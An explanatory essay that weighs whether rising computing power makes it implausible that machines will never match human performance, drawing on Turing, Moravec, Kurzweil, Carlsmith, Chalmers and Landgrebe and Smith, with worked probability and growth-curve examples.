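# Does growth in computing power make it implausible that machines can never match people?

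## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as conversing, calculating, planning and playing chess. The philosopher René Descartes argued in 1637 that machines could never do such things as well as people. The mathematician Alan Turing expected in 1950 that they could, though only a few electronic computers were working at the time. One argument for Turing's view is that machines keep gaining computing power while people stay much the same, so the claim that no machine will ever perform at the human level is a strong one and needs a strong reason.

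The dispute is about performance. A *passing machine* performs as well as people on a stated test, so that the test does not distinguish it from them or score it below them. It need not be conscious or understand anything. The *Impossibility claim* is that no machine, however built and however long we wait, will be a passing machine.

### The premises

In numbered steps the argument runs as follows.

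1. The computing power of machines keeps growing.
2. Human ability stays roughly constant.
3. A machine's performance rises with its computing power.
4. So anyone who claims that no machine will ever pass must give a special reason why the rise stops short of the human level.

Step 4 has to be weaker than "some machine will pass", because a score can keep rising without ever reaching the human level. Let M(C) be the best score that a machine with computing power C can get on the test, and let H be the human score. Even if M rises as C grows, it will overtake H only if it has no ceiling below H. A score that goes 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each time covering half the remaining distance to 100, rises forever but would never reach a human score of 101. The premises therefore do not rule out the Impossibility claim, but its defender needs to show that M has a ceiling below H, that C will stop growing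 too soon, or that H is rising too.

Turing (1950) came close to this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He asked whether a particular digital computer could be made to do well in a game of conversation if it had adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate programme. He also suspected that people thought poorly of machines because the ones they had seen had very little storage. He wrote that complaining that a machine cannot behave in many different ways is just saying that it cannot have much storage capacity.

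Turing's list has three ingredients, though, and growth in hardware supplies only two of them, storage and speed. Somebody still has to find the third, the programme. Premise 3 holds only to the extent that people find better programmes alongside better hardware, or because of it. This is probably the part of the argument that most needs scrutiny.

### Measuring machines and people

Engineers count computing power in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as the training run that adjusts an AI system to fit data. FLOP per second measures speed. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

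The best-known evidence for premise 1 is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. At the revised pace, the number grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. Despite its name, Moore's law is a manufacturing trend that can slow or stop, and it doesn't measure what machines can do.

People's mental ability is usually measured with IQ tests. The makers of a test *norm* it by giving it to a sample of a chosen population and setting the scale so that the population's average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score of 115 is therefore one standard deviation above that population's average. Because the makers reset the average to 100 each time they norm a test, a steady average IQ is not evidence that human ability is steady, and it can't be used to support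 premise 2.

The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next that researchers found in many countries in the twentieth century. It shows up when people take a test with an older generation's norms and average more than 100. According to Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, people may be no smarter than their ancestors, but their minds have changed. James Flynn, for whom the effect is named, traces the change to the industrial revolution, with its mass education, smaller families and technical jobs. Whether any of this counts against premise 2 depends on what ability means.

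A machine's result also needs a *human baseline*, which is the human score it is compared with and a specification of which people took the test and what tools they used. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program from 2003 that beat the average score of 100 on some IQ tests. The program had about 960 lines of code and a word list, and it exploited the small number of formats used for most of the questions. It passed those tests if the baseline is the average person, and computing power seems to have contributed little to its scores.

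### "Never" and "not yet"

P(x) means "x is a machine that passes the stated test". "Some machine will pass" has the form ∃x P(x), meaning that P(x) is true of at least one x. "No machine will ever pass" is its denial, ¬∃x P(x), which is equivalent to ∀x ¬P(x), meaning that any given machine, at any date, does not pass. A single success confirms the existential statement and refutes the universal one. Even a thousand failures would not refute the existential statement or prove the universal one, because the next machine may pass.

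Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, reads Turing's thesis this way, as an existential hypothesis that there is, or can be, a thinking machine. Turing's main opponent, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, held that there is not and cannot be one. Refuting Turing by observation would require searching all of space and time and finding no such machine, which nobody can do. Gonçalves notes that the philosopher Karl Popper analysed this asymmetry between existential and universal statements, and that Turing had seen at least part of it himself. Turing's illustration was an English child who has only met English speakers, decides that everybody speaks English, and concludes that it is silly to learn French. He thought people who have seen thousands of clumsy machines reason about machines in general in much the same way.

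The asymmetry helps Turing's side less than it may seem to. A hypothesis that no failure can count against is safe partly because it predicts so little. Adding a date makes it refutable. Turing did this with a prediction for "about fifty years' time", which would have been wrong if every machine had failed by then, though the undated hypothesis would not have been refuted. The claim that no machine has passed yet can also be checked, because it concerns a finite record.

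Some universal negatives can be proved. For example, there is a proof that no largest prime number exists. But a defender of the Impossibility claim cannot rest it on the record of failures so far. The special reason that step 4 requires has to be something like a proof or a law of nature.

The definition of "machine" also matters. Turing wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He then noticed that a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He did not want to call that constructing a thinking machine, so he allowed only digital computers. The Impossibility claim covers machines of every kind, so one digital computer that passes is enough to refute it. Proving that no digital computer can pass would not establish the claim, because some other kind of machine might still pass.

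### Four senses of "impossible"

People who call a human-level machine impossible may mean quite different things, and computing power bears on only some of them.

A thing is logically impossible if supposing that it exists leads to a contradiction. Turing gave an example from mathematical logic. For any digital computer, there are yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of machines that it will answer wrongly or never answer. More hardware does not help, because the result holds even for a computer with unlimited storage. Whether people have the same limit is a separate question.

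Something can be free of contradiction and still be physically impossible, because the laws of nature or the size of the universe rule it out. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that looks up a ready-made response to every input it could meet at each stage of its life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a lookup table for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would have about 10^22278 entries, far too many to fit into the observable universe. If each exchange multiplies the size of the table by the same factor, that factor is more than 10^445, and no plausible growth in hardware could keep up. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* when it can be solved in theory but the resources needed grow so fast with its size that no physical computer could supply them. McDermott's figure applies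 only to machines that look up their replies, so it doesn't rule out a machine that works them out.

Other things are technically impossible at present. Turing noted in 1950 that no engineer or chemist claimed to be able to make a material indistinguishable from human skin, though he said it might be done one day. Some things are just not worth the effort. Turing's example was a machine that enjoys strawberries and cream. He thought someone could perhaps build one, but "any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic".

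*Principled impossibility* covers logical and physical impossibility, which more time or money cannot remove. *Practical delay* comes from technical obstacles and cost, which growth in computing power could affect if computing power is what is lacking. Faster chips do little for artificial skin but help a good deal when a machine loses track of a conversation because it lacks storage. Cheaper computing also makes an attempt less expensive, although it gives nobody a reason to make one. If nobody ever tried, no machine would ever pass, but that would not support the Impossibility claim, which is about machines "however built".

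Descartes found an obstacle in the machines he could picture and extended it to all machines. He argued that reason is a universal instrument, while each organ of a machine serves some particular action. In the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints, he concluded that it is "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to have enough organs to act in all the contingencies of life as people do. That may well have been right about machines with one part for each job, but Gonçalves points out that Turing had a different kind of machine in mind. With enough storage and speed and the right programme, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states one after another, so it doesn't need a new organ for each new task.

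### The Turing test

An existential hypothesis needs an agreed idea of what would count as a positive instance. The *Turing test* is the best-known proposal. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must then say which is which. The person's task is to help the judge answer correctly, and the machine's is to cause a wrong answer. Typing hides voice and appearance, but the judge can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

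Turing introduced the imitation game with a man who pretends to be a woman, then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. This measures the machine against a human baseline. His forecast for the end of the century instead used a fixed threshold. He predicted that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

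Those numbers are part of the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the pass mark, the length of the conversation, the number of exchanges and sessions, and the skill of the judge and the human player can all be adjusted. Turing varied the design himself. In a 1952 BBC discussion that Gonçalves quotes, he proposed a jury of people who are not experts on machines, and allowed that success might take at least 100 years.

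Whether a machine passes depends heavily on the test's settings. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell the machine from a person better than chance. A machine could therefore fulfil Turing's forecast and still, on a strict reading, fail the test.

The number of sessions matters too. Suppose judges identify a machine correctly 80 per cent of the time, which misses Turing's mark. In a trial of ten independent sessions, the chance that seven or fewer verdicts are correct is about one in three, and the machine will then seem to have met the mark. With a hundred sessions, the chance of 70 or fewer correct verdicts drops to about one in a hundred. The claim that some machine will pass means little, as does its denial, unless someone fixes the test's settings and doesn't change them after seeing the results.

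### Passing the test and understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that discussions of Turing often treat as one. The Turing Test Claim is that if something passes the test under sufficiently demanding conditions, we have very good reason to think it intelligent. The Thinking Machine Claim is that a suitably programmed computer could pass the test. People can accept either claim without the other. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds people divided in this way over large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text to produce text. Some hold that these models have passed and so show signs of intelligence, some that they have passed but are not intelligent, and some that they have not passed.

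The argument from computing power concerns only the Thinking Machine Claim, so the Chinese Room, the most famous argument against thinking computers, does not settle it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who carries out by hand, rule by rule, the program of a Chinese speaker. The room produces good Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in it understands Chinese, and that a digital computer running the program would not understand it either. Even if he was right, his conclusion is about understanding and sets no limit on performance, since he assumed that the room converses well.

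Searle's conclusion can also be used to argue about performance, which may explain why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his argument among the objections to the Thinking Machine Claim. If only something intelligent can pass the test, and no digital computer can be intelligent, then no digital computer will pass. This inference is valid, but the Chinese Room doesn't support its first premise, since in it we are to imagine a system that gives all the right answers without understanding any of them. One could reply that such a room is only logically possible, and that nothing in the physical world would converse that well without understanding. That would be the kind of reason step 4 requires, but it would need a separate argument.

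## The case that growing computing power makes impossibility implausible

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He spent most of his 1950 paper answering objections, and based his positive case on rough estimates of what a machine would need to play the imitation game. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made larger estimates and forecast when machines would have the hardware to match a brain. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a machine could do what a brain does, which no hardware forecast can show.

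### Turing's estimates of storage and labour

Turing measured storage in binary digits, each a 0 or a 1. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The Manchester computer, which he programmed, held about 165,000. He blamed small stores like these for people's low opinion of machines.

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. Turing favoured the low end and believed that most of this capacity was used to store visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game well took more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind man. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9 digits. The Manchester machine's storage would have had to grow by a factor of about 6,000, or between twelve and thirteen doublings, to reach 10^9. Turing was not worried about speed,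 because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

Writing the programme was harder. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. That comes to 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits, so he seems to have assumed that the programme would fill the whole store and that nobody would take a day off. With 250 working days a year, the total is 7.5 × 10^8, which is still close. A large organisation could pay for that much labour. However, the estimate only counts digits written, so it holds only if the sixty workers know what to write.

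Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a programme for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to programme. The proposal matters for premise 3, that performance rises with computing power, because it lets the machine do some of the programming. A learning machine with more storage and speed can take in more teaching. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he didn't consider the experiment a real success.

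### Moravec's estimate and the rising water

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. In his survey of robot vision, 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) was enough to track a white line and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road, while 1,000 MIPS would give a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Programs that read printed text also improved with faster computers. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

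This evidence supports premise 3, since better programs arrived along with better hardware. It is not conclusive, because programmers also had those decades to think of better methods, and Moravec's cases come from fields that did improve.

To estimate the computing needed to match a whole brain, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is 8 × 10^14 binary digits, about 800,000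 times what Turing thought the imitation game required, but Moravec was trying to match everything a brain does and not just good conversation.

The scaling assumes that a piece of brain does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. Moravec tried to check it against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for the scaling. I think the support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and a ratio of one three-hundredth would probably have seemed plausible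 too.

Another of Moravec's examples shows that total computing power is a poor guide to ability in any one skill. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, which is about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's estimate, one human brain does that much work in a second and a half. He argues that this is because people are strong in skills that mattered for survival and weak in skills far removed from it. He estimated that people do general step-by-step calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second.

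Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is like water slowly flooding the land. It had reached the foothills by 1998, about fifty years after covering the lowlands, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. Conversation good enough to pass a Turing test presumably belongs near the top, with social interaction.

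In this picture the land stays where it is (premise 2), the water keeps rising (premise 1), and no peak is infinitely high. Someone who holds the Impossibility claim would deny the third assumption, and nothing else in the picture supports it. The heights are also assigned partly in hindsight, since the main evidence that chess lies lower than conversation is that machines reached it first. Still, anyone who says that one peak will stay dry for ever has to explain what makes it different from the hills already under water.

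### Kurzweil's comparison

In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second. He said biological intelligence is fixed, because it is "an old, mature paradigm", while machine computation grows exponentially. He expected total machine computation to overtake the human total in the 2020s, "at least from a hardware perspective". He also has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029.

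In his talk *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimated that each human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or 2 × 10^26 for ten billion people. He put the total for machines at a millionth of that, and he believed that computing power doubled every year. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so on these assumptions machines would match the human total in about twenty years. He gave the date as around 2030.

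Kurzweil says the number of calculations a human brain performs is fixed, not that human test scores are. The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations, doesn't refute him, because people could score higher without their brains performing more calculations. For the same reason, his figure cannot show that H, the human score on a stated test, stays constant.

Kurzweil also answered people who expected the growth to stop. He said Moore's law was only the fifth technology to sustain it. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, but by then transistors were already used in radios and could replace them. He expected chips built in three dimensions to come next. This history makes another successor more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

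Kurzweil (2001) used a legend in *Turing's Prophecy* to explain why people underrate the growth in computing power. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. After 32 squares he has about 4 billion grains, which an emperor can supply, but all 64 squares come to about 18 million trillion. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings in computing power between the relay computers of the early 1940s and 1995, so someone who judged computers by that record would be considering only the growth that corresponds to the first half of the board.

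Kurzweil recognized that more computing power doesn't produce the software. Without the right methods, he said, one would just have an extremely fast calculator. He planned to copy the brain's methods, and he pointed to detailed models of about fifteen brain regions that process sound, built by the researcher Lloyd Watts and his colleagues. He also argued that the brain's starting design must be manageable, because it comes from a genome of about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to about 23 million.

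This resembles Turing's hope for the child's brain and has a similar gap, because a short description can still be very hard to find. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry turns it into a brain, so its length leaves out part of what a programmer would have to supply.

### How the hardware estimates have fared

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

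- One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- Another takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information.
- The last uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

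He found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, based mostly on the first method. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He gave less weight to Moravec's kind of estimate, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 are both within his range, if one instruction or calculation counts roughly as one FLOP.

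The price forecasts can be compared with 2020 hardware. Carlsmith lists the V100, a processor that AI researchers used widely, at about 10^14 FLOP per second for about $10,000. Moravec had made two forecasts. The earlier one, which he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled up from the retina by neuron count and gave only 10^13 operations a second for the brain. Kurzweil's forecast comes from *The Singularity*, a talk that dates to about 2001, since he gives his age as 53.

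| Forecast | Operations per second for one brain | Price and date | What that price bought in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier estimate | 10^13 | $10,000, by 2020 or 2030 | About 10^14, ten times more than needed |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | About $1,000, before 2030 | About 10^13, ten times too little |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000, by about 2021 | About 10^13, some 2,000 times too little |

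Moravec's 1998 forecast was holding up well in 2020. It had most of a decade left, and three or four more doublings in the computing power a dollar buys would fulfil it. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, quotes a later text in which he equated the personal computers of 2008 with a brain of about 0.1 grams. A human brain is about 15,000 times heavier, so computing power would have had to double nearly fourteen times before 2030, or once every nineteen months. Kurzweil's forecast on price was much too early, partly because his target was 200 times higher than Moravec's.

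Cost aside, the hardware existed by 2020. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is above the top of his range and 4,000 times Moravec's figure. But he warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because a machine also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough, and somebody has to create the software.

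Training a program takes even more computing power than running it, so a computer fast enough to run software that matches the brain may be far too slow to train it. One of Carlsmith's examples is a program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A V100 working at full speed would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second but would take about 28 hours to train the program.

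Moravec expected machine performance to lag behind hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines running at 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected hardware of that speed to become cheap.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Carlsmith assumes that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle do any cognitive task that a brain can. Moravec and Kurzweil need the same assumption, and counting instructions per second does not support it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for something close to it. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

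- E1. The human brain is a machine.
- E2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- E3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
- E4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

E1 uses "machine" for any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in a lawful way. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no sign that the brain is an exception. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied E1, arguing that a theorem in mathematical logic shows people are more sophisticated than any machine. Someone could also deny it by holding that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain and changes what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence for an intervention that nobody could emulate, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

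Chalmers supports E2 by claiming that one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, down to the smallest parts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both held that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that both still allow the brain to be mechanical in some other way. Penrose holds that it relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm, and Dreyfus allows that it may work through something like networks of simple connected units. If so, Chalmers argues, people could build a machine that uses those processes.

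That reply defends the idea that a machine could pass, but it weakens the argument from computing power. If Penrose were right, a machine would pass because its parts used a new kind of physics, and a thousandfold growth in FLOP per second would have done little to bring that machine closer. The reply works better as an answer to Dreyfus, since ordinary computers can simulate networks of connected units.

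E3 is close to true by definition, because an emulation reproduces behaviour. Searle and Block object that an emulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, and the Impossibility claim is also about behaviour.

Chalmers restricts the term "defeater" so that "absent defeaters" does not simply mean "unless the conclusion is false". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. An obstacle that meant people never had the capacity would instead count against E2. A defeater, like a simple failure to try, does not support the Impossibility claim.

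As before, let M(C) be the best score that a machine with computing power C can get, and H the human score. Let B be the computing power needed to emulate a brain that converses at normal speed. A machine with computing power B can run the emulation, so M(B) is at least as high as the emulation's score. If the emulation does as well as the person it copies, then M(B) ≥ H, and M has no ceiling below H. Hardware growth shows that C is rising, but the emulation argument is needed to show that some finite C would be enough.

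Chalmers's argument doesn't establish how large B is. Simulating every particle in a brain might take far more computing power than anyone could ever build, in which case E2 would be true in principle but useless in practice. Carlsmith's range is some evidence that a much coarser model would be enough, so his figures and Chalmers's argument depend on each other.

Chalmers offers a second argument that doesn't involve copying brains. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck. The possibility of luck is hard to dismiss because, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, only a species in which it did evolve could discuss the question. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a prima facie case.

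He also thought that software was the main bottleneck and that extrapolating hardware "is not a good guide". In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

### When a rising curve crosses a fixed level

Suppose the human score stays at H and the best machine's score at time t is f(t). The function f rises without bound if, for every level L, there is a time after which f(t) stays above L. In that case the machine eventually overtakes people, because H is one such level. The argument is valid for any H, but unbounded growth is a very strong condition, and a curve with a ceiling below H fails it.

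Early results may not show whether a machine's score will reach the human level or level off below it. Suppose the human level, H, is 100. One machine gains two points a year, so f(t) = 2t. Another follows f(t) = 90(1 − e^(−t/45)), which starts at the same rate but levels off towards 90. After five years the scores are 10 and about 9.5, a difference that ordinary noise in testing would hide. After fifty years the first machine has reached 100, while the second scores about 60 and will always stay below 90.

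Exponential growth in hardware may produce only linear growth in scores. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power adds five points. A machine that is 50 points below the human score then needs 10^10 times more computing power, which takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years. Scores on this curve have no ceiling, so they eventually pass any fixed level if the hardware keeps growing. If the hardware stops growing after 40 years, the machine ends up about 20 points short.

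Nothing physical grows for ever, so f must have a ceiling. The argument requires only that this ceiling is above H and that f grows enough to reach H. In a reply to critics reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil grants that exponential trends level off, but says that this one can continue until machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than biological intelligence. Chalmers says more cautiously that human processing is unlikely to be close to the limits of what is physically possible. The emulation argument supports the point these two claims share, that the ceiling is above H.

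A curve whose ceiling is exactly H is a special case, because it approaches H but never reaches it. It may be the right curve for a Turing test, in which a machine can hardly do better than be indistinguishable from a person. But any real test has a finite number of verdicts. If judges pick out the machine 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, it takes about 10,000 verdicts before the difference is twice the usual random error. In any shorter trial the machine will probably pass, even though f(t) is still below H.

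### How evidence changes the probability of impossibility

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what hardware growth can and cannot do. Let I be the hypothesis that passing is impossible in principle. If p is the probability of I beforehand, a is the probability of the evidence if I is true, and b is its probability if I is false, then the probability of I afterwards is

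pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the reasoning works. They start with p = 0.2.

| Evidence | a, if passing is impossible | b, if passing is possible | Probability of I afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows | Any value above 0 | The same value | 0.20 |
| No machine passes while hardware is scarce | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| No machine passes while hardware is ample | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
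| A machine does something that I makes unlikely | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The first row contradicts a common version of the argument. Chip makers would have improved their chips whether or not a machine could ever pass, so the improvement alone is no evidence against impossibility in principle, and the probability stays at 0.2.

Hardware growth changes how much other evidence counts. When machines had only a 2 per cent chance of passing in some period even if passing was possible, failure was almost certain either way. Their failure therefore raises the probability of impossibility only from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.203. Moravec describes such a period, from 1960 to 1990. The cost-effectiveness of computers improved enormously, but researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people, and a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS. He estimates that this is a hundred-millionth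 of the brain's computing power, so those thirty years of disappointing results were weak evidence about what machines could eventually do.

When hardware is ample, a lack of computing power can no longer explain why machines fail. If the Impossibility claim (I) starts with a probability of 0.2, and a machine would have a 60 per cent chance of passing if I were false, then the probability of I rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38 when none passes. After a second such period, with the same chances again, it would be about 0.61. So growth in computing power can end up supporting the Impossibility claim if machines keep failing.

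How far it helps depends on whether hardware was the only thing missing. Someone who agrees with Chalmers that software is the bottleneck might give machines a 10 per cent chance of passing even with ample hardware. Failure would then raise the probability of I only from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22, because missing methods could still explain the failure even though scarce hardware no longer could.

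The achievement in the last row lowers the probability of I the most, from 0.2 to 0.01 / 0.49 ≈ 0.02, because it has a 5 per cent chance if I is true and a 60 per cent chance if I is false. More hardware counts against impossibility mainly because it can bring about such achievements.

Whether an achievement counts against impossibility depends on what the defender of impossibility said beforehand. Kurzweil reports that Dreyfus predicted in 1965 that machines would never match human skill at chess. Deep Blue's victory counts heavily against that view. Someone who had said only that no machine would ever hold a normal conversation could also have expected Deep Blue to win, so for that person a and b are about equal and the probability hardly changes.

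## The case that no computer can match people even in principle

People who think that no computer can ever match people can accept every forecast of hardware growth, because they do not attribute machines' shortcomings to a lack of computing power. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines lack a mathematical model of human intelligence and that nobody will ever be able to supply one. Lucas and Penrose argue from mathematical logic that for any machine, however large, people can recognise truths that it cannot prove.

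### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument and answer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

- L1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
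- L2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
- L3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
- L4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that makes up human intelligence.

If L1 to L3 are true, a faster computer only runs an inadequate model faster. Landgrebe and Smith stress that their claim is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". It is the kind of special reason needed to answer the argument from computing power because, if true, it would mean that no machine that works by running programs could reach the human score.

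Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from what they call logic systems, whose behaviour equations can capture however many parts they have. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the first edition, lists seven features that they ascribe to complex systems, and gives the weather and the stock market as examples. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time, the parts play different roles, and all four basic physical forces are typically at work. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its interactions with its surroundings keep changing. It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones. It is also non-ergodic, and Landgrebe and Smith base the formal part of their argument on this feature.

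### From non-ergodicity to a changed distribution

A process is ergodic if the average along one history, followed for long enough, equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X(t), this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞,

where E[X] is the average over all histories. Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every particle is equally likely, over time, to be anywhere in the bottle.

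Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average factor is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth over all possible gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, so a single gambler loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run. If everyone starts with $1, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $130, while a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a cent. About 86 per cent of gamblers have lost money by then, and a lucky few account for the high average.

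Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n training examples,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is its answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how bad the mismatch is. R̂ is a good guide to the program's error on new cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and their environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution that a machine meets in use will always differ from the one it learned from. A low R̂ then guarantees nothing about later performance.

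The gamble is a counterexample to this step. In every round, it multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. A program that records a few thousand rounds can estimate those odds and work out that most gamblers will end up poor, even though wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may well be true, but then some property of complex systems other than non-ergodicity has to change the distribution.

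The formal definition they take from the mathematician George Birkhoff shows the gap more clearly, because it applies to systems whose probabilities stay fixed over time. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The process is non-ergodic because the average over both coins is 50 per cent heads, but the share of heads in any single run approaches either 90 or 10 per cent. Yet anyone who has watched a thousand tosses can predict the share of heads in the next thousand very well.

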